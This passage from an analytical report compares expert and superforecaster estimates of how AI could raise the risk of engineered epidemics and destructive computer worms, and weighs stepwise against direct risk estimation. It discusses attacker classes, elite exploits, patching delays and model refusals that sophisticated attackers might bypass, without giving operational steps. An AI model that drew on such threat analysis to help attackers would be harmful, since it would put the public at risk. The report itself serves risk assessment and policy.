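Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti looked for experts whose published work took different positions, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. He asked each reviewer to spend about five hours on the review. Reviewers gave a low and a high value for every parameter, saw the estimate the model implied, and then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. After reading a summary of the group's answers and reasons, they could revise their answers.

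The median reviewer put the risk at 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti concludes that the reviewers' medians were similar to his own estimates, and they were if one allows for the width of the intervals, but the reviewers expected AI to make much less difference than he did.

| | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI | Median expert, baseline | Median expert, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
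| Capable people | 89,000 | 981,000 | 75,000 | 350,000 |
| Epidemic risk per year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

A government deciding whether to require safeguards cares about the marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds, and the expert reviewers were not especially close to Righetti on that measure. His estimates imply a marginal risk of 0.9 percentage points a year, and the experts' medians imply 0.4. The gap is wider for deaths, with 12,000 additional deaths a year in his model and 2,000 based on the experts' medians. The experts' figures are approximate because they are calculated from separate medians, so the middle answers with and without AI may come from different people.

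The reviewers had also read a draft containing his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that this gave them more information but also anchored them to his estimates.

Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. On some parameters, one person's 90% interval lay entirely below another's, so the first person gave at most a 5% chance to values that the second considered at least 95% likely. Well-informed, well-calibrated people would rarely disagree that much about the same quantity, so some of the intervals were probably too narrow, or the reviewers interpreted the parameters differently.

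Uncertainty also grew with each stage of the model. The median expert's baseline interval spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people (20,000 to 238,000), two for epidemic risk (0.01% to 1%), and more than three for deaths per year (58 to 237,000). A few enormous epidemics account for much of the uncertainty about deaths. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. Subject experts thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the history of natural ones suggests.

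The abstract on GovAI's website gives Righetti's own estimate as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures match the reviewers' medians but differ from the results in the full report.

### The larger survey

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey introduced earlier, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then gave new estimates under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI systems had shown a particular capability in early 2026.

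The median expert's baseline of 0.3% is not directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15%, because the survey's question involves a death toll ten times higher than the one in his model and is not restricted to small groups. We can't tell from the two numbers whether the experts were more worried than Righetti about lone attackers or were also thinking of states and accidents.

The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% a year assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting experiments. It rose to 1.25% assuming AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a specified virus task in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

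Experts gave a slightly higher estimate for a high score on a test of written questions (1.5%) than for evidence that half of non-experts can do the work (1.25%). If practical skill is what stops most attackers, the evidence about non-experts should be much more alarming. The difference between the estimates is too small to mean much in a group of 46, and experts may have assumed that a system with such a score would have other dangerous abilities. But they may also have read more into the benchmark than it can show, which is the inference gap that divided the experts in SaferAI's pilot.

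The survey also asked about two measures to reduce the risk. AI companies would not release their leading systems for download and would protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where half of non-experts could complete the task.

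The experts' estimates support these measures as a way of reducing total risk, but don't show that the measures would cancel the effect of AI. The measures lower the estimated risk to 0.4%, only 0.1 points above the baseline, which offsets about 90% of the increase. But screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so the risk with screening and without AI might be below 0.3%. In that case, AI would still be adding more than 0.1 points.

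Experts and superforecasters agreed less in older estimates than in the 2025 survey. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from an earlier tournament of the risk that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population. The forecasts imply an annual risk up to 2030 of 0.18% according to experts and 0.04% according to superforecasters. For 2030 to 2050, the figures rise to 0.35% and 0.06%. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part. The event was also far more extreme than the one in the 2025 survey, so the groups may agree about moderately large epidemics but disagree about catastrophic ones.

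The two groups' medians also don't show how much people within each group disagree. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar event. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, equivalent to at most one such epidemic every 20,000 years, and another quarter gave 1% or more, equivalent to at least one a century.

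### Can text teach laboratory skill?

Much of the disagreement about AI uplift concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An AI system that works through text can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the work requires practical skill rather than knowledge of what to do.

Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty. Others thought that most novices could succeed with courses and other material on the internet.

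Experts who consider the work difficult point out that an experiment that works in one laboratory often has to be adapted before it works in another, and that the reasons for a failure may not appear in any publication. Several drew on their experience training students, who can need months to carry out a procedure even with a supervisor beside them.

Other experts argue that much of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that better equipment and simpler procedures have since removed some of the difficulty. AI systems also do well on questions that virologists wrote to require practical experience, which suggests that at least some supposedly tacit knowledge is available in writing. People also differ in talent, so a model of rare attackers has to allow for unusually able novices as well as average ones.

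The available estimates don't settle the dispute. In a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues, which Righetti cites, twelve experts put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. Answers to a survey by Williams and colleagues imply about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti also uses error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, but only as a rough check. They give about 0.02% for the less skilled group and 13% for the more skilled. His own estimates for the two groups are 1% (90% interval 0.1% to 4%) and 20% (90% interval 5% to 50%).

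Part of the difficulty is that success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Survey respondents put graduates' chance of success at 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Together, the survey's answers about persistence and success imply that people willing to work for at least a year account for 63% of graduates' overall chance of success.

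AI that helped only the most persistent attackers would have a limited effect. Even if every graduate who worked for a year succeeded, the overall success rate would be about 8%, compared with 11% in the AI scenario. To reach 11%, AI would also have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months. Experts who agree that AI teaches well can still disagree about whether it would teach these people fast enough for them to succeed before they give up.

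Trial results also can't be copied directly into the model, because attackers may not persist for as long as the trial lasts. Righetti's AI scenario refers to a three-month trial and adds the full ten-point gain to the graduates' success rate. But he estimates that about two thirds of the attackers who put in a month of effort would stop before three months. If only those who continued gained ten points, the average gain would be about three points. People who worked for longer might gain more than ten, so the right adjustment could be higher or lower than three.

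Sceptics also question whether anyone has enough evidence to make these estimates. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that assessing the risk requires both a sound account of how AI could increase it and a robust way to test that account. It found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Laboratory trials can address part of this objection, but they can't show how many people would set up their own laboratory or want to cause an epidemic.

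### Would easier attacks attract more attempts?

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for science graduates and other people because more of them might try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. With attempt rates kept at their baseline values, the reworked AI scenario gives 0.69% a year instead of 1.14%, so nearly half of the increase over the 0.16% baseline depends on this assumption.

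The assumption matters this much only because AI also improves laboratory success. If attempt rates doubled and nothing else changed, the risk would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%, because few people, graduates or not, could carry out an attack. A small rise in attempts should therefore worry experts who expect AI to teach laboratory skills to millions of people much more than those who doubt it can teach these skills.

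Righetti's sensitivity tests show the same interaction on a larger scale. If only graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only their attempt rate rises, to one per million, the median stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

Even the baseline attempt rate is extremely uncertain, because nobody knows how many people have seriously considered such an attack. Righetti compared several indirect ways of estimating it.

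| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to obtain similar weapons | about 0.01 for science graduates |
| Known plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Extreme beliefs, and how often people act on them | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey answers about science graduates | at most 0.01 to 100 |
| Survey answers about biology PhDs | at most 1 to 100 |

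He gave the survey less weight than the historical comparisons because some answers seemed unreasonably high, which may mean that participants misread the question. A rate of 100 per million would mean 2,000 attempts a year if it applied to all 20 million science graduates. He estimated 0.03 per million for graduates and 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, each with an interval spanning a factor of 100. The median superforecaster among his reviewers gave a range for graduates about three times higher than his.

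Public records probably miss many attempts, since police may stop a plot without announcing it and people may give up before anyone notices. For one toxin, US records suggest about one incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If records of epidemic plots were as incomplete, the baseline would be far too low. Government agencies may hold better evidence, but outside experts can't check it.

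There are good reasons to expect few bioterrorism attempts even if attacks become easier. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs or shootings get it with less effort. An epidemic could also kill the attacker's own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Terrorists also tend to prefer methods that have worked before.

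Other experts reply that lone attackers may have no supporters to protect, and that mass death is the aim of some doomsday and anti-human ideologies. An unprecedented attack may appeal to someone because it would shock people. The September 11, 2001 attacks had no close precedent either, and al-Qaeda's leaders went ahead despite early doubts about the plan's scale and complexity.

None of these arguments directly addresses how much attempts would rise as success became more likely. They might rise sharply, because a project that takes three months and has a 20% chance of success is more attractive than one that takes a year and has a 1% chance. Publicity might also inspire copycats, as some studies suggest it does with suicides and mass shootings. On the other hand, COVID-19 showed everyone how powerful epidemics can be, yet al-Qaeda and the Islamic State don't seem to have given biological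 weapons more attention as a result. That is useful evidence about organised groups, but lone attackers may respond differently. A pandemic also shows what a virus can do without making anyone better at producing one.

Parry and colleagues' survey offers an indirect comparison with Righetti's model. When forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded at the main laboratory tasks with AI, compared with 5% without it, their median estimate of epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly more than double. In Righetti's model, the same fivefold increase in laboratory success for everyone except biology PhDs doubles the risk if attempt rates stay fixed, and more than triples it if attempt rates also double, as in his AI scenario. The forecasters' answer is closer to the version without additional attempts. But when they imagined a 50% success rate with AI, their median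 rose to 1.3%, which falls between the two versions. They were also estimating a broader risk that included accidents, so their answers are weak evidence about what they expected attackers to do.

### Does a suitable design exist?

Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a capable and determined attacker would cause an epidemic, with an interval from 10% to 40%. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable design is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which gives 16%, and rounds this to 20%.

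Among both the experts and the superforecasters surveyed, many thought it likely that a suitable design exists, many thought it unlikely, and fewer gave answers in between. Averaging the answers would hide this split, as it did in SaferAI's pilot.

If one expert gives a 95% chance that a suitable design exists, another gives 5%, and both accept Righetti's other values, they would put the chance of an epidemic after a release at 38% and 2%. The reworked baseline risk would then be 0.31% a year for the first expert and 0.016% for the second, a nineteenfold difference. Righetti's interval for the chance of an epidemic after a release is 10% to 40%, which includes the first expert's estimate but not the second's.

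Some of the split came from the question's wording. A few participants who answered above 95% cited past pandemics as proof, although the same pathogens might not cause a new pandemic now that many people have immunity. Others weren't sure whether to allow for public health measures, which they were meant to do. Righetti therefore gave the survey answers little weight and relied more on private conversations with specialists. Those specialists also disagreed, so clearer wording would probably not have removed the two peaks entirely.

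Righetti also considered a scenario in which AI helps discover a suitable pathogen, as well as helping with planning and laboratory work. He raised the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. His overall risk estimate rose from 1.05% to 1.3% a year, and his estimate of annual deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000. The median expert reviewer's estimate of the risk rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%, but their estimate of annual deaths rose from 7,000 to 68,000. These experts expected AI-assisted discovery to add deaths mainly by making epidemics deadlier, rather than more frequent.

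This crux is harder to settle in public than the dispute about laboratory skill. Researchers can measure how well novices do on a harmless laboratory task, but they can't test whether a dangerous pathogen would spread among people, and animal experiments are an unreliable guide. Discussing particular pathogens could also help an attacker, so Righetti withheld some of his reasoning and offered to share more with certain decision-makers. As a result, most readers can see that the experts disagree but can't examine their strongest arguments.

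## Where do experts disagree about AI-assisted computer worms?

Experts and superforecasters mostly agree that worms would become several times more costly if AI could write the most powerful attack tools for moderately skilled hackers. They disagree about who would release the worms. In the survey for Halstead and Righetti's report, the median expert estimated a 35% chance that a leading state would be willing to release one in a given year, while the median superforecaster estimated 5%. The superforecasters worried much more about criminal groups.

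The report covers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines, and it counts only economic damage. It excludes worms built for spying or physical sabotage.

### Five kinds of attacker

The model sorts attackers into five classes, using the same RAND scale as SaferAI's cyber models. The numbers of attackers are rough estimates from the survey.

| Class | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
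| Hobbyists | Amateur hackers | About 1 million |
| Lone professionals | Individual skilled hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Teams of ten | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100 to 1,000 |
| Mid-level states | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| Leading states | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

Each class has a capability and a willingness. Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member could launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would want to if it could. The model combines them like this:

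P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − capability × willingness)

expected damage = P(at least one attack) × damage per attack

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the classes are multiplied together. Suppose there are only two classes, hobbyists with a capability of 1% and a willingness of 90%, and states with a capability of 90% and a willingness of 10%. The chance of an attack is 0.9% from hobbyists and 9% from states. The chance that neither attacks is 99.1% × 91%, or 90.2%, which leaves a 9.8% chance of at least one attack. At $20 billion per attack, the expected damage is about $2 billion a year.

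If AI raises the hobbyists' capability to 20%, the chance of an attack from them becomes 18% and the total becomes 25.4%. Expected damage rises to $5.1 billion, so the marginal risk is $3.1 billion a year.

The model counts only the first major attack in a year, because that attack might lead companies to improve their defences or inspire imitators. It would therefore count 2017 as one attack, although North Korean and Russian worms appeared less than seven weeks apart that year. The model also treats the classes as independent, which they weren't in 2017, because the Shadow Brokers leak had put the same tools within reach of both countries.

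Another simplification probably makes the estimates too low. The model assumes that all members of a class are equally capable, so a capability of 25% means a 25% chance that the whole class can release a worm. But suppose four lone professionals want to release one, and each independently has a 25% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, but the model would give 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

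### The skill that holds attackers back

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, gives a remote attacker a high level of control, and works on more than ten million systems.

Their AI estimates all assume a hypothetical test result called Elite Exploit Uplift. In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of lone professional hackers to find suitable flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI system and that it has no safeguards. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach this level around 2030, and the median expert slightly later.

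The main reason for choosing this skill is that the two most recent major worms relied on it. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, are the only worms since 2009 in the report's dataset, and both used elite exploits from the Shadow Brokers leak. Analysts at the US National Security Agency had reportedly spent almost a year on the best known of these exploits.

Prices also suggest the skill is rare. Brokers who supply governments pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If even a small share of the many thousands of lone professionals could write one, competition would quickly push the price down. A preliminary analysis that Halstead and Righetti ran with Claude Opus 4.8 found about four elite exploits in known attacks from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The developers of these exploits were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies and one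 prize-winning security researcher.

However, the events of 2017 also suggest that the remaining work is difficult. Once the exploits were public, any of about a million hobbyists could have tried to build a destructive worm with them, and some probably wanted to. Yet states carried out both major attacks, and North Korea's worm contained many errors. The hobbyists may have lacked the skill or run out of time, since the exploits became much less useful after a few months as people updated their computers. An AI system that writes elite exploits might well do the remaining work too, because both tasks draw on general programming ability.

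A worm may also not need elite exploits. Reviewers of the report suggested that it could cause similar damage by combining weaker exploits, relying on users to take some action, or changing its own code as it spreads. Scientific American has described a laboratory prototype that uses AI to learn instead of following fixed instructions. Its creators kept it in an isolated virtual environment. A company that tests only for elite exploits could therefore miss a dangerous capability that appears earlier.

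### Who answered

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded, two of whom completed a shorter version. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts responded.

The organisers recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. The experts read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' own estimates, so they had less to anchor on than the reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model. They didn't discuss the questions or see one another's answers, so they couldn't find out whether they had understood a question differently.

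In the first wave, participants estimated the total risk directly, looking three months ahead. The published estimates of capability and willingness come from the second wave, when participants looked a full year ahead. The stepwise and direct results therefore differ in date as well as method, and the expert groups also differed in size.

### Two estimates of the total

Using the stepwise model, Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hypothetical capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. The upper end of each 90% interval is ten to a hundred times the lower end.

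Participants didn't estimate the damage per attack, so Halstead and Righetti did. They put the cost of WannaCry at $1 billion to $4 billion and the cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure is based mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in losses at companies the worm hit and $7.3 billion further down their supply chains. For larger attacks, Halstead and Righetti used scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

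The study's chapter on damage gives a final range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today, but its results chapter uses $1 billion to $150 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the first range is $39 billion and the middle of the second is $12 billion, so the choice of range alone changes a central estimate by a factor of three. Because the experts', superforecasters' and authors' totals all use the same damage range, part of the agreement between them comes from that shared assumption.

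The direct estimates, all for 2026, show a similar proportional increase for both groups.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | 12% → 41% | 5% → 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

These are 3- to 4.5-fold increases. The baseline chances of a $10 billion worm also look reasonable, since NotPetya was the only attack of about that size between 2009 and 2025, a rate of 6% a year.

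The dollar estimates differ much more than the multiples do. The median expert's answers imply $52 billion a year in damage above the baseline and the median superforecaster's imply $23 billion, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion in the stepwise model. Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage totals implausible because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year, so they give these answers less weight.

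Part of the gap comes from extreme outcomes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without better AI. That small probability alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected damage. The stepwise model has an upper figure of $150 billion, which practically rules out such outcomes. People find it hard to tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but here the difference could change expected damage by several billion dollars a year.

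### Different attackers, similar totals

The next table gives the median estimates without further progress in AI. Each cell lists the authors, then the experts, then the superforecasters.

| Class | Willing to attack | Can write elite exploits | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
| Lone professionals | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
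| Teams of ten | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| Mid-level states | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
| Leading states | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

Experts all agree that hobbyists can't write elite exploits and that leading states can. They disagree about which actors in between could attack, and about which organised groups and states would want to.

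Experts within each group also disagreed, which the medians don't show. Some gave mid-level states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to write elite exploits, while others gave them more than 50%. No expert may have given the 27% in the table, because with only four experts the median is the average of the two middle answers. Halstead and Righetti adjusted their own capability estimates for the middle classes to be roughly in line with the survey, so those estimates are not independent evidence.

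They did not do the same for willingness, where the differences are largest. They put the probability that at least one team of ten would be willing at 4%, because criminal groups were able to release destructive worms between 1998 and 2008 but never released one expecting widespread destruction. Notoriety hurts these groups' business. The group behind the Conficker worm, for example, infected about ten million machines but attracted so much attention that it never used them for a major attack. However, there may be a thousand such teams, including terrorist organisations, and only one would need to be willing.

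North Korea is the main concern among mid-level states. It has already released one destructive worm, WannaCry, is under heavy sanctions, and has few internet-connected systems of its own to lose. But if it wants money, it has good reason to prefer targeted theft. The payment addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, while a recent theft from a single cryptocurrency exchange took up to $1.5 billion.

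For leading states, the paper's 3% estimate is close to the historical rate of one attack, NotPetya, in 26 years. NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, and Russia hasn't released a comparable worm since. The experts' 35% estimate is hard to reconcile with this record. Combined with their capability estimates, it implies a 32% chance each year of an attack by a leading state. At that rate, there would be only about a 1% chance that such attacks occurred in at most one year between 2009 and 2025. The experts may have expected more conflict between states, or may have counted smaller worms that the historical data leave out.

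With these medians, the formula gives a 38% chance of at least one attack a year for the experts, 26% for the superforecasters and 4% for the authors. These products of medians are rougher than the report's simulations. Halstead and Righetti count estimates within a factor of ten as broadly agreeing, so these qualify even though the highest is nine times the lowest.

The experts' and superforecasters' totals are much closer to each other, but the two groups expect different attackers. Leading states account for about 79% of the experts' total and 17% of the superforecasters'. Teams of ten account for almost none of the experts' total and 40% of the superforecasters'. Taking the lower of the two groups' estimates for each class of attacker gives a 13% chance of an attack, and taking the higher gives 47%. The disagreements about each class therefore partly cancel in the totals, which makes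 the risk look better understood than it is.

### Why the cancelling may stop when AI improves

The historical record is better evidence about capability and willingness together than about either alone. If mid-level states release no major worms for several years, they may be unable or unwilling to. Someone who thinks they are able will conclude that they are unwilling, but someone who thinks they are unable can still believe they are willing.

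The survey fits this explanation. For mid-level states, the experts' medians imply 15% capability and 57% willingness, while the superforecasters' imply 67% and 18%. The capability estimates differ by a factor of 4.5, but the resulting chances of an attack are similar, at 8% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. If AI made these states fully capable and nothing else changed, the chances would become 57% and 18%, and the experts' estimate would go from slightly lower than the superforecasters' to three times as high.

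Other changes in capability have similarly uneven effects. Each row after the first in the table below changes the estimate for one class and keeps the baseline estimates for the rest. These figures are calculated from the medians and are not the participants' own answers for the AI scenario, which covered every class.

| Chance of at least one attack a year | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
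|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 38% | 26% |
| 25% of lone professionals can write elite exploits | 6% | 38% | 27% |
| 25% of lone professionals can do everything | 25% | 51% | 44% |
| All teams of ten can do everything | 8% | 75% | 92% |

AI help with writing exploits barely raises the risk from lone professionals on its own, because few of them could do the rest of the work. If AI also did that work, the authors' total risk estimate would be six times the baseline. The hypothetical test measures only exploit writing, so two people could accept the same result and still reach very different estimates. Testing whether hackers can complete a whole harmless worm in a sealed environment would be more informative.

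The last row depends almost entirely on how willing criminal and terrorist groups are to attempt a worm attack. Their willingness had little effect on the experts' baseline, because the experts thought these groups were almost incapable of one, but it could determine how large the risk is once AI gives them the skill. As with the attempt rate for bioterrorism, no experiment can settle how willing they are.

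### Safeguards and early access for defenders

In the first wave, participants compared the scenario's default, an AI system that anyone can download and that refuses no requests, with two alternatives. In one, the company keeps control of the system, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and protects it against attempts to bypass the refusals. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version for four months, while the public has only the protected one. After that, anyone can download the unrestricted version.

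The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would lower the chance of a $10 billion worm, but participants disagreed widely about how much. Many thought refusals would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. They expected more sophisticated attackers to get around the protections, or to steal the system and sell access to its exploits. Some pointed out that an attacker's request can look just like a legitimate researcher's.

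Refusals would therefore do little to stop leading states, which account for most of the baseline risk in the experts' estimates. They could do more to limit the risk that AI adds, if that comes mainly from lone professionals.

Several participants doubted that four months of early access was long enough for defenders to find and fix the important flaws. Others argued that the later public release would cancel much of the benefit. The question covered one year, which may have favoured this policy, because a four-month delay removes a third of the time in which attackers could use the unrestricted system. If the risk were the same every month, the estimate for that year could fall by up to a third even if defenders fixed nothing.

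### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The stepwise model assumes that AI has no benefits for defence, so its estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion makes no allowance for attacks that better defences would prevent. Participants could allow for those benefits in their direct estimates. Several expected a dangerous period just after a new capability appears, even though AI helps both attackers and defenders.

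Halstead and Righetti give a reason to expect such a period. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and it can help them write exploits and fixes faster. But a fix only protects people once they install it, and AI does less to speed that up. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a typical fix.

Users seem to be installing security fixes faster than they used to. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, 80% of the servers had the fix within 10 days and more than 92% within 23 days. The report estimates that 90% of users of common software now install fixes within two weeks to three months. The remaining 10% can still be a large target. If a program runs on 100 million machines, that is 10 million, about the number an exploit must work on to count as elite.

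The authors therefore expect AI to increase the risk for between two weeks and three months after a release, unless governments or companies find ways to speed up installation. They are unsure about the longer term. Developers can use AI to find flaws before they sell a product, and defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months as checked software replaces older versions. The size of that benefit depends on how much new software people write and how many flaws AI keeps finding in programs already in use.

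## Is an estimate built from steps better than a direct one?

Experiments show that breaking a quantity into parts improves estimates when the quantity is extreme and unfamiliar, but can make them worse otherwise. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI misuse, so modellers and their critics argue from experience and from studies of other subjects.

SaferAI's modellers debated this question with a critic in a public online discussion of their cyber models in 2026. The critic guessed that experts would do better to learn everything testers knew about a new system and then estimate the total annual damage, rather than estimate each step from benchmark tasks. The critic thought benchmark scores were little help in judging the likely impact of a system such as Claude Mythos Preview.

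The critic also objected that the multiplication ignores how attackers respond to profits and how companies and governments respond to losses. These responses could change the total a great deal, and an expert who estimates the total directly can allow for them.

The modellers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier and agreed more readily on the answers. The critic thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with the model, and using only their answers about the steps hides that disagreement. The modellers answered that experts may give different totals because they picture different attacks, and that narrow questions help prevent this. They admitted that the benefit of better answers might be lost when the model combines them, but considered that a fault of the model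 rather than the elicitation.

Separating the two faults helps a modeller decide what to fix. It helps a policymaker less, because they use the total, and good answers are no use to them if the formula is bad. The critic's proposal also changes two things at once, since it gives experts more information and asks them a broader question. SaferAI could provide the fuller description and still ask about each step. The critic expected direct estimates to do better even then, but showing this would require a comparison that changes one thing at a time.

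Whatever its accuracy, an estimate built from steps shows where the risk comes from, which a single direct estimate does not. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk of a nuclear accident than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later began with minor events of this kind. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human experts' answers made the total much more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores, which suggests what kind of test is worth building.

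### What experiments on decomposition have found

In a typical experiment, some people estimate a quantity directly and others estimate its parts. If the quantity is the number of haircuts in a country each year, the second group estimates the population and the yearly number of haircuts per person, and the researcher multiplies the two.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made the other estimates worse.

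Experiments on probability distributions, which are closer to what risk modellers need, have had mixed results. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found that decomposition improved calibration, while Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, found no improvement in accuracy or calibration. SaferAI's modellers cite three further studies in favour of decomposition, published between 1988 and 1996, but acknowledge that these may not apply to their kind of model.

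The total damage from AI misuse is extreme and uncertain, which favours breaking the estimate into steps. But this works because people know the parts better than the whole. Most people have a reasonable idea of how often they get a haircut, but nobody has a comparable idea of how many people would release a pathogen if they could.

A little arithmetic shows how well experts must know the parts. Suppose each of *n* parameters is typically wrong by a factor of *d*, and the errors are independent. They partly cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of

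d^√n

If four parameters are each off by a factor of 3 and the errors partly cancel, their product is off by a factor of about 9, slightly better than a direct estimate that is off by a factor of 10. With nine parameters, the product is off by a factor of 27, and the direct estimate is much better. To match the direct estimate, each of the nine parameters would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 2.2. If the errors all point the same way, none of them cancel, and even the four-parameter product is off by a factor of 81.

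Simple forecasting methods often match complicated ones when data are sparse, partly because each extra quantity to be estimated adds its own error. *Simple versus Complex Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and in the 25 with numerical results, complexity increased forecast errors by 27% on average. Most of this evidence comes from fields where outcomes are frequent enough to score forecasts. It supports keeping a misuse model short, though a short model can still contain several steps.

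A past frequency can be the simplest model. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that engineers usually didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam, even though about one in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction, but it collapsed in 1976. Direct expert judgement can also fail badly. The paper describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

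### How a long chain makes a risk look too small

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and assumed a 50% chance at each, which gives about 1.6% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast as his main example of an error he thinks people make whenever they list many stages and multiply their probabilities.

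One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but Silver's method had a weakness. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should rise. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that Silver pictured each later stage without updating his beliefs about Trump for the earlier successes.

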